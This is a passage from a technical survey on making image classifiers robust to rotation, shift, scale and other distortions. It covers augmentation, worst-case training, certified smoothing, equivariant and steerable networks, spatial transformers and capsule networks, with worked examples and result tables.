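Fully connected networks later caught up. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues trained networks with up to 12 million weights. They distorted the whole training set afresh before every pass, so a network rarely saw the same image twice. They combined elastic warps, changes of size, and rotations or shears of up to 15 degrees. For the digits 1 and 7, which look alike, the limit was 7.5 degrees.

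Their best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits after 114 hours of training on a graphics card. Simard and colleagues' convolutional network misread about five more, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, the result shows that distorted copies and enough computing can make up for the lack of convolution on small centred digits. A follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), combined several such networks, each trained on digits normalised in a different way.

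### Tangent distance

Tangent distance, which Simard, LeCun and Denker proposed in 1992, gives a classifier some tolerance to distortion without making any copies. When a picture x starts to shift, each pixel's brightness changes at a certain rate. The list of these rates is the tangent t, and for a small shift a the new picture is roughly x + at. Each kind of distortion has its own tangent. With T_x for the table of all the tangents of x, and T_y for those of y, the tangent distance is

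D(x, y) = minimum over a and b of ‖(x + T_x a) − (y + T_y b)‖

The lists a and b specify how far each picture moves along each distortion. Finding the best values is an ordinary least-squares problem, which a computer can solve directly.

A soft stroke with brightness values x = [0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0] becomes y = [0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0] when it shifts one pixel to the right, and the Euclidean distance between the two is 2. The tangent for a shift to the right is half the difference between each pixel's left and right neighbours, or t = [−0.5, −1, 0, 1, 0.5, 0]. If only x may move along its tangent, to x + at, the distance to y is smallest at a = 1, where it is 1.2. In the comparison by Simard and colleagues, a classifier using tangent distance had an error rate of 1.1%, the same as their two-layer network trained with affine copies.

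The distance does not fall to zero because the tangent is a straight-line approximation. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, show that part of this error matters even for very small movements if the program blends neighbouring pixels in the usual way. Let C be a pixel's brightness and L and R those of its left and right neighbours. If the program reads the picture at a point a to the right, with a between −1 and 1, the pixel changes by exactly

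a(R − L)/2 + |a|(L + R − 2C)/2

The tangent contains only the first term. At the peak of the stroke, L = R = 1 and C = 2, so the first term is zero and the second is −|a|. Moving the stroke half a pixel either way lowers the peak from 2 to 1.5, but the tangent predicts no change.

The missing terms also cause errors when distortions combine. If a rotation moves a pixel one way and a shift moves it back by the same amount, the pixel stays put, but adding separate |a| corrections would count both movements. Bounja and Sakat instead calculate one correction for the combined movement. They used it to predict whether 16,384 distortions of 256 photographs would change the label given by a small ConvNeXt. The predictions were wrong in 10.2% of cases, compared with 12.0% when they added separate corrections. Measuring the network's response directly along each combined movement did slightly better,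 at 10.0%, but took more computation.

### Results on distorted images

Engstrom and colleagues tested augmentation by training new versions of their networks on pictures randomly rotated and shifted within the same range as their grid test. The table lists ordinary accuracy, then worst-case accuracy over the grid.

| Training (ordinary / worst-case, %) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
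| Standard | 99.3 / 26.0 | 92.6 / 2.8 | 76.0 / 31.4 |
| Small pixel changes | 98.7 / 1.2 | 80.2 / 6.0 | not reported |
| Random distortions | 99.5 / 95.8 | 90.0 / 58.9 | 66.0 / 32.9 |
| Worst of ten distortions | 99.5 / 97.3 | 91.3 / 69.2 | 76.1 / 52.8 |
| Worst of ten, plus a vote | 99.4 / 97.0 | 93.4 / 77.3 | 74.9 / 56.5 |

Training on randomly distorted copies nearly solved the problem for digits and helped a great deal on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 10 points.

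The gain on ImageNet was small because training on random distortions made the network more stable but less accurate, and the two changes almost cancelled. The standard network kept the right answer under every tested distortion for 41% of the pictures it classified correctly before distortion (31.4 divided by 76.0). After training on random distortions, the share was 50%. The gain was larger when a black border kept the whole picture in view, with worst-case accuracy rising from 15.4% to 28.5%.

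The augmented ImageNet network did better on randomly distorted pictures (68.6%) than on undistorted ones (66.0%). One possible reason is that it rarely trained on upright pictures. If the rotation angle is drawn uniformly from −30 to 30 degrees, only one copy in 30 is within a degree of upright. But the network trained on the worst of ten distortions also had few upright pictures in its training data, and it lost no accuracy on undistorted pictures, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

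Training against small pixel changes, the standard defence against adversarial examples, did not help reliably. On CIFAR-10, it raised worst-case accuracy by three points but lowered ordinary accuracy by twelve. On MNIST, it lowered worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%.

### Training on the worst of ten

The network usually classifies a randomly distorted copy correctly. Suppose 5% of the allowed distortions make it misread a certain picture. A single random copy is then harmful only once in 20 passes on average, but a set of ten includes at least one harmful copy with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

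Engstrom and colleagues therefore drew ten random distortions of each training picture, ran the network on all of them, and trained on the one with the largest error. This approximates a different goal from ordinary augmentation:

minimise the average over (x, y) of the maximum over T of L(f(Tx), y)

Each training step runs the classifier forward ten times instead of once before updating the weights, so training takes about six times as long. Searching the full grid of 775 distortions would be far too slow, and following the slope of the error to find harmful distortions misses most failures, as described in the section on accuracy losses.

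The extra work helped most on ImageNet, where worst-case accuracy was 20 points higher than with random distortions and ordinary accuracy returned to its original level. Training on a wider range of distortions, with rotations of up to 40 degrees, helped a little more on the small images but lowered worst-case accuracy on ImageNet from 52.8% to 50.2%. Among the images that the best of these ImageNet networks classified correctly without distortion, almost a third were misclassified under at least one tested distortion.

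### Voting over distorted copies

Distorted copies can also help after training. Engstrom and colleagues made several copies of each test picture, randomly shifted by up to 5% of its size and rotated by up to 15 degrees, and used the label the network chose most often.

Voting helps if the network is right on most of the nearby copies. If it is right on 70% of them and the errors are independent, a majority vote over eleven copies is right 92% of the time. If it is right on only 30%, the vote is right 8% of the time, so voting makes things worse.

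Voting raised worst-case accuracy from 52.8% to 56.5% for the ImageNet network trained on the worst of ten, but lowered it from 26.0% to 18.8% for the standard digit network. The grid test may already have rotated a digit by 30 degrees, and the vote can rotate it by another 15, well outside the range that network can classify. Voting also lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's ordinary accuracy from 92.6% to 80.4%.

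On the small images, worst-case accuracy was highest for networks that were trained on the worst of ten distortions from the wider range and then used voting to make predictions. It reached 98.5% on MNIST and 81.5% on CIFAR-10.

### Why the learned tolerance is narrow

ImageNet networks train on randomly placed crops, so they are equally likely to see a picture and the same picture shifted by one pixel. Azulay and Weiss argue that this fails to teach the networks to ignore such a shift because a network can reach zero training error by learning to ignore shifts only in pictures like those in the training set.

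ImageNet's pictures have a strong photographer's bias, because people tend to put the subject in the middle and fill the frame with it. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes by hand in its pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that both the position of the eyes and the distance between them fell in a narrow range. Random crops vary the dog's position and size, but they start from a picture in which the dog is already large and central.

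This explains why one-pixel shifts changed far more labels for unusual pictures than for typical ones. Three networks with different designs failed about equally often on pictures with the same level of similarity to the training set, which suggests that the shared training pictures caused the failures.

But unusual pictures may be harder to classify, so the network is less sure of its answer and a small change to the picture can flip that answer. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence in its answer for a picture predicts how stable the other networks' answers are, though less well than the picture's similarity to the training set does.

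Azulay and Weiss tested the effect of augmentation more directly by training three ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10: one without augmentation, one on pictures shrunk and placed at random positions on a black background, and one on enlarged and cropped pictures. They then shifted test pictures of many sizes by one pixel. Augmentation made the networks more stable mainly at the sizes they had trained on. Azulay and Weiss saw no sign that either augmented network had learned to ignore shifts in general.

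The tolerance even depends on what fills the gaps at the edges, as mentioned earlier. The table gives Engstrom and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10 networks, with the gaps filled by black pixels or by a mirror image of the picture's edge:

| Worst-case accuracy (%) | Tested with black | Tested with mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with black | 59.9 | 40.6 |
| Trained with mirror | 41.5 | 54.0 |
| Trained with both | 57.0 | 52.6 |

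Changing the filling lowered accuracy by 12 to 19 points, although the rotations and shifts were the same. Training on both kinds of filling recovered most of the loss. So augmentation can help a network tolerate more variations, but the designer has to think of each one in advance. A later section covers whether far larger photograph collections supply enough variation by themselves.

To make distorted copies more useful for training, *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) adds a penalty based on attribution maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the label. The penalty is meant to keep the network relying on the object rather than the background after a distortion. In one example, an ordinary network calls a rotated milk can a cocktail shaker, while the network trained with the penalty identifies it correctly. In other examples, the penalty stops the most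 influential area from moving onto the background. These examples illustrate the method but don't measure how often it succeeds.

### Classes that lose accuracy

Augmentation can raise a network's average accuracy while making it worse at recognising particular things. The most common augmentation for photographs, random resized cropping, cuts out a random part of the picture and enlarges it to the network's input size. This shifts and rescales the picture's contents and stretches them slightly. The usual setting allows crops as small as 8% of the picture's area.

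Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet many times with different minimum crop sizes. Smaller crops raised average accuracy, but accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46%, and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%. When they reused the trained features to classify species in iNaturalist, cropping during the ImageNet training also lowered accuracy on one class from 70% to 30%.

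They attribute this to differences in how much of a picture is needed to recognize each class. For some classes, 8% of the picture is enough to identify the object, while for others recognition starts to suffer when half of the picture is missing. A small crop of a picture from the latter classes keeps its label but no longer shows what the label describes, so the network learns from wrong examples.

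The number of classes that suffer is less certain. Balestriero and colleagues tested each class for evidence that cropping had failed to raise its accuracy. At the 95% confidence level, 4.5% of the 1,000 classes showed such evidence, but chance alone could produce up to 5%. The results at the 99% level are stronger evidence, since 2.6% of classes passed and chance would account for at most 1%. For a small ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, the shares at that level were 0.0% and 0.7%, no more than chance could produce. Uneven effects on classes also occur without distorted copies. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, affected far more classes than cropping did, including 15.3% for ResNet-50.

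ImageNet's labels also exaggerate the losses, because each picture has one official label even if it shows several objects or fits two nearly identical classes. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, repeated the experiment and also scored the networks with newer labels that accept any reasonable answer. The 50 worst-hit classes lost an average of 5 points under the official labels but only 1 under the newer ones. For barn spiders, the strongest cropping gave the highest accuracy under the newer labels.

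Some of the losses were real, and Kirichenko and colleagues traced them to pairs of classes that cropping makes more alike. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network starts to label pictures of wheels as cars. Of the confusions they studied in the most affected classes, about 53% were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 21% were between things that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard. Another 16% were between classes that are practically the same, and 10% were between unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

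This explains why the classes that cropping harmed still lost accuracy when Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping them. In the example, the wheel pictures would be left whole, but the misleading crops of cars would stay in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted the cropping of classes like "car", which the network had begun to assign to other objects more often. For each of these classes, they chose the crop size that gave the fewest total mistakes, counting both the objects of that class that the network missed and the other objects it wrongly put in that class.

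| Cropping (accuracy, %) | All classes | 50 worst-hit classes | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
| Mild for every class | 74.7 | 59.1 | 75.5 |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.1 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
| Adjusted for 50 classes like "car" | 76.7 | 56.3 | 77.8 |

The adjustment gave the worst-hit classes about half the accuracy gain that mild cropping would have given them, and average accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Cireşan and colleagues had taken a similar precaution with digits by rotating 1s and 7s less than the others. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) later introduced a method that treats training as a two-player game and narrows the accuracy gap between classes on several datasets.

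### Guarantees from averaging

A vote over distorted copies can come with a proof if the classifier draws the copies in the right way. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, rotate a picture by random angles from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and return the label that the network f gives most often. Suppose f gives one label to at least a share p of the copies and any other label to at most a share q. The result of the vote then stays the same for every rotation of the picture up to

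r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left. With σ = 10 degrees, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(q) is −1.28, so the guarantee covers 12.8 degrees.

The proof uses the fact that rotating by γ and then by β is the same as rotating by γ + β. If the picture is rotated by γ, the angles of the copies follow the same bell curve, but with its centre moved to γ. The old and new curves overlap, so most of the angles that gave the right label before are still likely. In the worst case, the angles where f fails all lie on one side, and the curve moves towards them. The share of right labels then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − γ/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the curve to the left of z. In the example, this share falls to one half when γ is 12.8 degrees.

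Rotating a real picture by one angle and then another doesn't give the same result as rotating it once by their sum, because the program has to blend pixels after each movement. A shift is the simplest example. Moving [0, 0, 1, 0, 0] half a pixel to the right gives [0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0], and moving it back gives [0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0]. The two movements should cancel, but they leave the picture blurred, at a Euclidean distance of about 0.6 from the original.

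Fischer and colleagues calculate a limit E on this error. They then replace f with a classifier that votes over copies of its input with random pixel noise added, which guarantees that its answer stays the same for any pixel change up to E. The full system therefore votes over rotated copies of the image, and classifies each rotated copy by a vote over noisy versions of it.

The hardest case is a picture that has already been rotated by an unknown amount. To guarantee that the original would have received the same label, the program has to bound the error for every original that could have produced the picture, which is slow and gives looser limits. A faster version estimates E from the training pictures, but its guarantee holds only with a certain probability. In tests on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, Fischer and colleagues guaranteed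 the answer for rotations of up to 30 degrees on 50% of the pictures.

The number of copies also limits the guarantee. *General Lipschitz* (2023) uses 1,000 copies per picture and allows a one in 1,000 chance of error. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same label, this shows only that the true share of copies with that label is at least 99.3%. Under Fischer and colleagues' formula, the guarantee cannot extend beyond about 2.5σ. A larger σ extends the limit, but f must then be right on more strongly rotated copies. This is one reason *General Lipschitz* first trains f on the same kind of distortions.

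*TSS* (2020) extended these guarantees to more kinds of image changes. According to *GSmooth* (2022), both TSS and Fischer and colleagues' method handle only simple changes whose combined effect is easy to calculate. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) avoids calculating displacements by adding the random variation to the code from which an image generator produces the picture. Its guarantee is expressed as a distance in that code, which is harder to interpret than an angle in degrees.

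Other methods prove that an existing network is stable without any voting. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) does this for rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size, including the effect of blending pixels. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers camera movements and tests a network that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible. The network had not been trained for robustness. The method could guarantee a stable answer for 16% of the test pictures when the camera moved by 10 centimetres, and for only 1% when it rotated by one degree. The network may still be stable on the other pictures, because a proof gives only a lower limit on worst-case accuracy. A search like Engstrom and colleagues' gives an upper limit, and the true figure can lie anywhere between the two.

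## Building in rotation and scale, or straightening the image first

An ordinary convolutional network reuses each filter at every position, but not at every angle or size. To recognise rotated pictures, it has to learn separate filters for the same edge at different angles. Training on distorted copies can teach it these filters, but each one uses weights and needs examples. Some networks avoid learning them separately by repeating each filter at several angles or sizes. Others straighten the picture before classifying it.

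### Four turns of one filter

*Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) applies each filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart. For example, a 2-by-2 filter might have weights 1 and 2 in its top row and zeros below, and an image patch might have values 3 and 5 above 1 and 0. Rotating the patch 90 degrees clockwise gives 1 and 3 above 0 and 5. The table shows the sum of products for each copy of the filter, with a slash between the rows of weights.

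| Filter turned by | Weights | Original patch | Turned patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 2 / 0 0 | 13 | 7 |
| 90° | 0 1 / 0 2 | 5 | 13 |
| 180° | 0 0 / 2 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 270° | 2 0 / 1 0 | 7 | 2 |

Turning the patch moves every response down one row, and the last response moves to the top. The largest is 13 both times.

In a full picture, each filter produces four feature maps, one per orientation. When the picture turns, the maps turn with it and change places. The filters in the next layer therefore need a block of weights for each of the four maps. To turn a filter, the program rotates every block and assigns it to the next map. After the turn, a filter that detected a horizontal stroke above a vertical one, as in a T, detects a vertical stroke to the right of a horizontal one.

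Write g and h for combinations of a position and a turn, f(h) for the incoming responses and ψ for the filter. The group convolution is

r(g) = Σₕ f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h)

where g⁻¹ undoes the movement g. If the picture moves by u, f(h) becomes f(u⁻¹h). Renaming the terms of the sum gives

Σₕ f(u⁻¹h) ψ(g⁻¹h) = Σₕ f(h) ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹h) = r(u⁻¹g)

so the same responses appear in new places. A ReLU acts on each number separately and doesn't disturb this. At the end, the network takes the maximum over all positions and orientations, which does not depend on their order. The final answer is therefore exactly the same for all four turns.

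Subsampling can break the guarantee here too. If a layer keeps columns 1 and 3 of a map with four columns, then after a half turn it keeps the original columns 4 and 2. Pooling in pairs avoids this because a half turn only swaps the two pairs.

At angles between the four turns, the output is only approximately stable. A gradient filter's response to a smooth brightness ramp is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the filter's direction and the ramp's. With four copies, the nearest is at most 45 degrees away, so the largest response is at least 71% of full strength. Eight copies raise this minimum to 92%, and sixteen raise it to 98%.

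### Results and computing cost

Cohen and Welling tested their network on rotated MNIST, a standard set of 62,000 handwritten digits rotated by random angles, with 12,000 set aside for training and model selection. An ordinary seven-layer network misclassified 5.03% of the test digits. Their network, which applied each filter at four rotations and took the maximum over the rotations at the end, misclassified 2.28%.

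Taking the maximum over rotations after every layer gave 3.21%. This discards the direction of each stroke before the network has used it, so two strokes that meet at a right angle become much harder to tell apart from two parallel strokes.

The extra copies require more computation. Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters to keep the number of weights about the same. But each filter produces four maps, so the network still has twice as many maps. Every map in one layer feeds every map in the next, so the network does about four times as many multiplications. Keeping the number of maps the same would leave the computation unchanged and cut the weights to a quarter. Researchers who say these networks add almost no computation are comparing networks with equal numbers of maps.

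Photographs usually have a right way up, so building in rotation is less obviously useful for them. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and Welling used eight copies of each filter, the four quarter-turn rotations and their mirror images. The error rate of a 44-layer ResNet fell from 9.45% to 6.46%, but only from 5.61% to 4.94% when the training data also included mirrored and slightly shifted pictures. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) could not reproduce these figures and found higher error rates for both the ordinary and the equivariant network. The equivariant network still did better, with an error rate of 8.06% against 13.10% without the extra training pictures and 5.78% against 7.66% with them.

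### Steerable filters

A square pixel grid makes it hard to turn a small filter by 20 degrees, because most of the weights land between pixels. Steerable filters avoid the blending. The gradient is the simplest example: from the horizontal and vertical gradients Gx and Gy, the gradient in any direction θ is

G(θ) = Gx cos θ + Gy sin θ

so two filters provide the response at every angle. Weiler, Hamprecht and Storath (2017), in *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs*, extend this to more complicated patterns. They build each filter as a weighted sum of fixed patterns

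τ(r) e^(ikφ)

where r is the distance from the filter's centre, φ is the angle around it, τ sets how the pattern fades with distance and k is the number of times it repeats around a circle. Turning the pattern by θ only multiplies it by e^(−ikθ). The network learns one set of weights, and the turned copies follow from this multiplication.

Close to the centre, a circle passes through only a few pixels, so a pattern that repeats many times around it would alias. Weiler and colleagues leave those patterns out. The image is still on a square grid, and Weiler and Cesa (2019) point out in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* that only 90-degree turns and reflections map such a grid onto itself. A network with 16 orientations is therefore exact for four of them and approximate for the other twelve.

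Weiler and Cesa compared 57 networks with about the same number of weights, each trained on 12,000 digits. The table shows some of their error rates.

| Orientations | Rotated digits (%) | Upright digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.87 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The gain on rotated digits levels off at about eight to twelve orientations. All the networks for rotated digits were also trained with further random rotations, so the gain is beyond what augmentation alone provides. The ordinary network's 2.87% error is much lower than the 5.03% in Cohen and Welling's test, which suggests that the advantage looked too large in their test because their baseline was weak. *Dense Steerable Filter CNNs for Exploiting Rotational Symmetry in Histology Images* (2020) separately compared networks of equal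 depth and similar size, and also found that every rotation-equivariant design beat the ordinary one on rotated digits.

Full rotation invariance helps little or not at all on upright digits, partly because the network can no longer use orientation to distinguish a 6 from a 9. Weiler and Cesa solved this by dropping the symmetry near the end of the network. They kept it in the early layers, where it is still useful because even upright digits contain strokes at every angle. With 16 orientations in those layers, the error rate on upright digits fell from 0.95% to 0.75%.

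The same approach works for photographs. Weiler and Cesa modified a wide ResNet to use eight rotations and their mirror images in the first third, four rotations and their mirror images in the second, and only mirroring in the last. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. AutoAugment is a strong augmentation method.

| Error (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, AutoAugment | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, AutoAugment |
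|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.87 | 2.6 | 18.8 | 17.1 |
| Equivariant, same number of maps | 3.28 | 2.39 | 17.4 | 15.6 |
| Equivariant, same number of weights | 3.13 | 2.05 | 16.8 | 14.3 |

The version with the same number of maps makes fewer errors than the ordinary network and needs no more computation. On CIFAR-10, the larger version made about a fifth fewer errors than the ordinary network, both with and without AutoAugment. All these results are for ordinary, unrotated test pictures.

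Weiler and colleagues did test unfamiliar rotations, by training networks on 12,000 upright digits and testing them on the other 58,000, turned by various angles. The ordinary network did badly on turned digits, while the steerable network with 16 orientations did quite well. When they added rotated copies to the training set, the ordinary network improved on average but got worse on nearly upright digits, while the steerable network did not get worse on them.

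Training on rotated copies can also help steerable networks. On rotated MNIST, it lowered the error rate of Weiler and colleagues' best network from 0.88% to 0.71%. In the test with upright training digits, copies turned by multiples of 90 degrees made no difference, because the network already treats those turns as equivalent. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025) still reports a gap between steerable networks trained with and without rotated copies.

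### Several sizes of one filter

Applying a filter to an enlarged picture gives the same result, apart from a constant factor, as applying a smaller filter to the original picture and then enlarging the response. A network can therefore apply each filter at several sizes, such as widths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. When the picture doubles in size, a response that appeared at width 2 appears at width 4.

Unlike orientations, which repeat after four quarter turns, widths have a smallest and a largest value. When the picture grows, a response at the largest width has no larger width to move to, so the guarantee fails at the ends of the range.

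Sosnovik, Szmaja and Smeulders (2019), in *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks*, build their filters from fixed patterns calculated in advance at each size, so the network never has to resize a picture or a feature map. On photographs, their layers' squared deviation from perfect scale equivariance stayed at about 6% or less of the squared response even with 50 layers, but it grew when they shrank a picture by more than a factor of 16.

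They then shrank MNIST digits to between 30% and 100% of their original size and trained on 10,000 of them.

| Error (%) | Without extra resizing | With extra resizing in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.56 | 1.96 |
| Scale-equivariant network | 2.08 | 1.76 |

Extra resizing helped the ordinary network slightly more than building in scale did, and the two together worked best. Both networks took 3.8 seconds per pass through the training data. With digits enlarged to 56 pixels, the scale-equivariant network took 6.8 seconds and the ordinary one still took 3.8. Rival methods that resize pictures or filters inside the network took 19 to 46 seconds.

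On STL-10, a small collection of 96-pixel photographs, the error rate fell from 11.5% for an ordinary wide ResNet to 8.5% for the best of three scale-equivariant versions. That version took the maximum over sizes at several points in the network, although pooling early over rotations had hurt Cohen and Welling's network. Another version, whose filters combined responses from neighbouring sizes, did worse than the ordinary network, with an error rate of 14.1%. Sosnovik and colleagues attribute this to the missing sizes at the ends of the range, which affect such filters most.

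### Straightening handwriting

Handwriting systems have long removed slant and differences in size before classification. A simple way to do this uses moments, which are sums that describe how the ink is spread out. Let f(x, y) be the amount of ink at a pixel, and measure x and y from the centre of the ink. Then

μ₁₁ = Σ x y f(x, y) and μ₀₂ = Σ y² f(x, y)

and the slant is μ₁₁/μ₀₂. Deskewing moves each pixel to

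x′ = x − (μ₁₁/μ₀₂) y

Suppose a stroke has three equal dots of ink at (−1, −2), (0, 0) and (1, 2). Then μ₁₁ is 4, μ₀₂ is 8 and the slant is 0.5. Subtracting half of y from x moves all three dots to x = 0, so the stroke is now vertical.

A shear by k adds kμ₀₂ to μ₁₁ and leaves μ₀₂ unchanged, so it adds exactly k to the slant. Deskewing removes this added slant for any digit. Apart from pixel blending and ink lost at the edges, a classifier that deskews its input is therefore invariant to horizontal shear without having to learn it.

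Moments can also set the character's size. If a method instead scales the character until its outermost pixels fit a box, one stray mark can shrink the whole character. For a vertical stroke of 20 pixels, a single dot 10 pixels beyond the end increases the height of the box by 50%, but it increases the standard deviation of the ink's vertical position, a moment-based measure of size, by only 21%. In the handwriting tests by Liu and colleagues, moment-based normalisation did better than methods based on the size of the box.

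### Spatial transformers

A photograph has no ink to measure, so a network has to learn how to straighten it. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) puts a small extra network in front of the classifier to predict the six numbers of an affine map from the picture. For each pixel of the straightened picture, the map gives the point in the original from which to take its value.

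The extra network can learn without being given the right pose. In the earlier example of blending, the brightness rises by 4 from one column to the next, so moving the point right by a tenth of a pixel raises the result by 0.4. The training procedure can therefore calculate how a small change in each of the six numbers would affect the classifier's error, and adjust the extra network to reduce that error.

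The table shows error rates on distorted MNIST digits for networks with about the same number of weights.

| Error (%) | Rotated | Rotated, resized and shifted | Elastic warps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2.1 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Fully connected, with transformer | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Convolutional | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Convolutional, with transformer | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The transformer helps least with elastic warps, which an affine map cannot undo. All the networks trained on digits with the same kinds of distortion as the test digits, so the results do not show whether a transformer can straighten a kind of distortion it was not trained on.

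Spatial transformers also helped with photographs. On house numbers photographed from the street, they cut the share of misread numbers from 4.0% to 3.6% when the pictures were closely cropped. With more background in view, the share fell from 5.6% to 3.9%, because the transformers cropped and enlarged the digits. The network ran only 6% slower. On photographs of 200 bird species, two transformers raised accuracy from 82.3% to 83.1% at the original resolution. Four transformers raised it to 84.1%, but they worked on pictures with twice the resolution.

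Some of the house-number networks straightened feature maps rather than only the picture. *Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance* (Finnveden, Jansson and Lindeberg, 2020) proves that this cannot, in general, make a network invariant to rotation. Suppose one feature map responds to the letter W and another to M. Turning a W upside down produces a response in the M map. Turning that map back puts the response in the right place but leaves it in the wrong map. A group convolution handles this case because its maps change places when the picture turns.

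Shifts don't cause this problem, since a shifted W is still a W. Finnveden and colleagues found that transformers acting on feature maps handled shifts well but were worse at compensating for rotation and changes of size. They got better results by straightening the image itself and letting the extra network share its first layers with the classifier.

### Choosing a pose for a fixed classifier

A trained classifier needs no changes if a separate program chooses the pose of the image, a method called canonicalisation. For quarter turns, the program makes all four rotated copies of the picture, scores each one using only its pixels, and passes the highest-scoring copy to the classifier. Rotating the input by 90 degrees produces the same four copies in a different order, so the program picks the same copy unless the top scores tie. Shifman and Weiss's crop selection works this way for shifts.

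The guarantee covers only the turns on the list. If the picture turns by 30 degrees, all four copies are new, and the program may give a different answer. A longer list leaves smaller gaps between angles but requires scoring more copies, and pixel blending degrades the copies at the added angles.

The program can choose the same copy whichever way a picture is turned and still choose one that isn't upright. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of upright pictures and 40% of the others, and the program finds the upright copy 95% of the time. Accuracy is then 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 40, or 87.5%, for every quarter turn. Without the program, accuracy would average 52.5% over the four turns. The program therefore raises accuracy by 35 points if all four orientations are equally common, but lowers it by 2.5 points if every picture is already upright.

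The choice of angle can also be unstable. One way to straighten a shape is to find its longest axis and turn it upright. If μ₂₀, μ₀₂ and μ₁₁ are the sums of x² f(x, y), y² f(x, y) and xy f(x, y), the axis lies at half the angle of the vector (μ₂₀ − μ₀₂, 2μ₁₁). For a round shape such as a 0, μ₂₀ and μ₀₂ can be equal. The axis is then at 45 degrees if μ₁₁ is 0.1 and at −45 degrees if it is −0.1, so a few altered pixels could turn the straightened picture by 90 degrees. A spatial transformer has the same weakness. Finnveden and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that the pose it predicts is correct or stays the same when the picture moves. SIFT reduces the risk by keeping several descriptions when two directions are almost tied, but a classifier that receives a single picture cannot do this.

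Some networks record the chosen pose instead of discarding it. *Image Transformations Unmasked* describes one by Jin Xu and colleagues at DeepMind, which shifts each feature map to align with the position of its largest value before subsampling, and stores the shift. When a second network used these records to rebuild pictures of clothing, the mean error fell from 0.0055 to 0.0033, but the test did not measure classification.

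### Capsules and affNIST

Capsule networks represent the pose of each part of an object. A capsule is a group of units whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length indicates how likely the part is to be present, and its direction describes the part's pose, such as its slant or width. Each capsule multiplies its vector by learned matrices to predict the pose of every larger object the part might belong to. A procedure called dynamic routing then gives more weight to predictions that agree with one another.

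*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017) tested whether this helps with unfamiliar distortions. The networks were trained on MNIST digits placed at random on a black 40-by-40-pixel background. The test set, affNIST, contains digits that are also rotated by up to 20 degrees, sheared by up to 45 degrees and resized by up to 20%. The capsule network classified 79% of them correctly, compared with 66% for an ordinary convolutional network, although both scored about 99.2% on undistorted digits.

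Those figures are correct, but the ordinary network was a weak baseline. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) point out in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* that it ended in fully connected layers, which are sensitive to position. They built a plain network with the capsule network's two convolutional layers, followed by global average pooling and an output layer. Trained to the same accuracy on undistorted digits, it scored 94.1% on affNIST with 5.3 million weights, compared with 13.5 million for the capsule network.

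Filter size also mattered. The original capsule network used 9-by-9 filters, while the ordinary network it was compared with used 5-by-5 ones. When Gu and colleagues used 5-by-5 filters in both, the capsule network scored 70.3% and the ordinary network 66.1%, so the capsule network's lead shrank from 13 points to 4. With 3-by-3 filters, the ordinary network scored higher.

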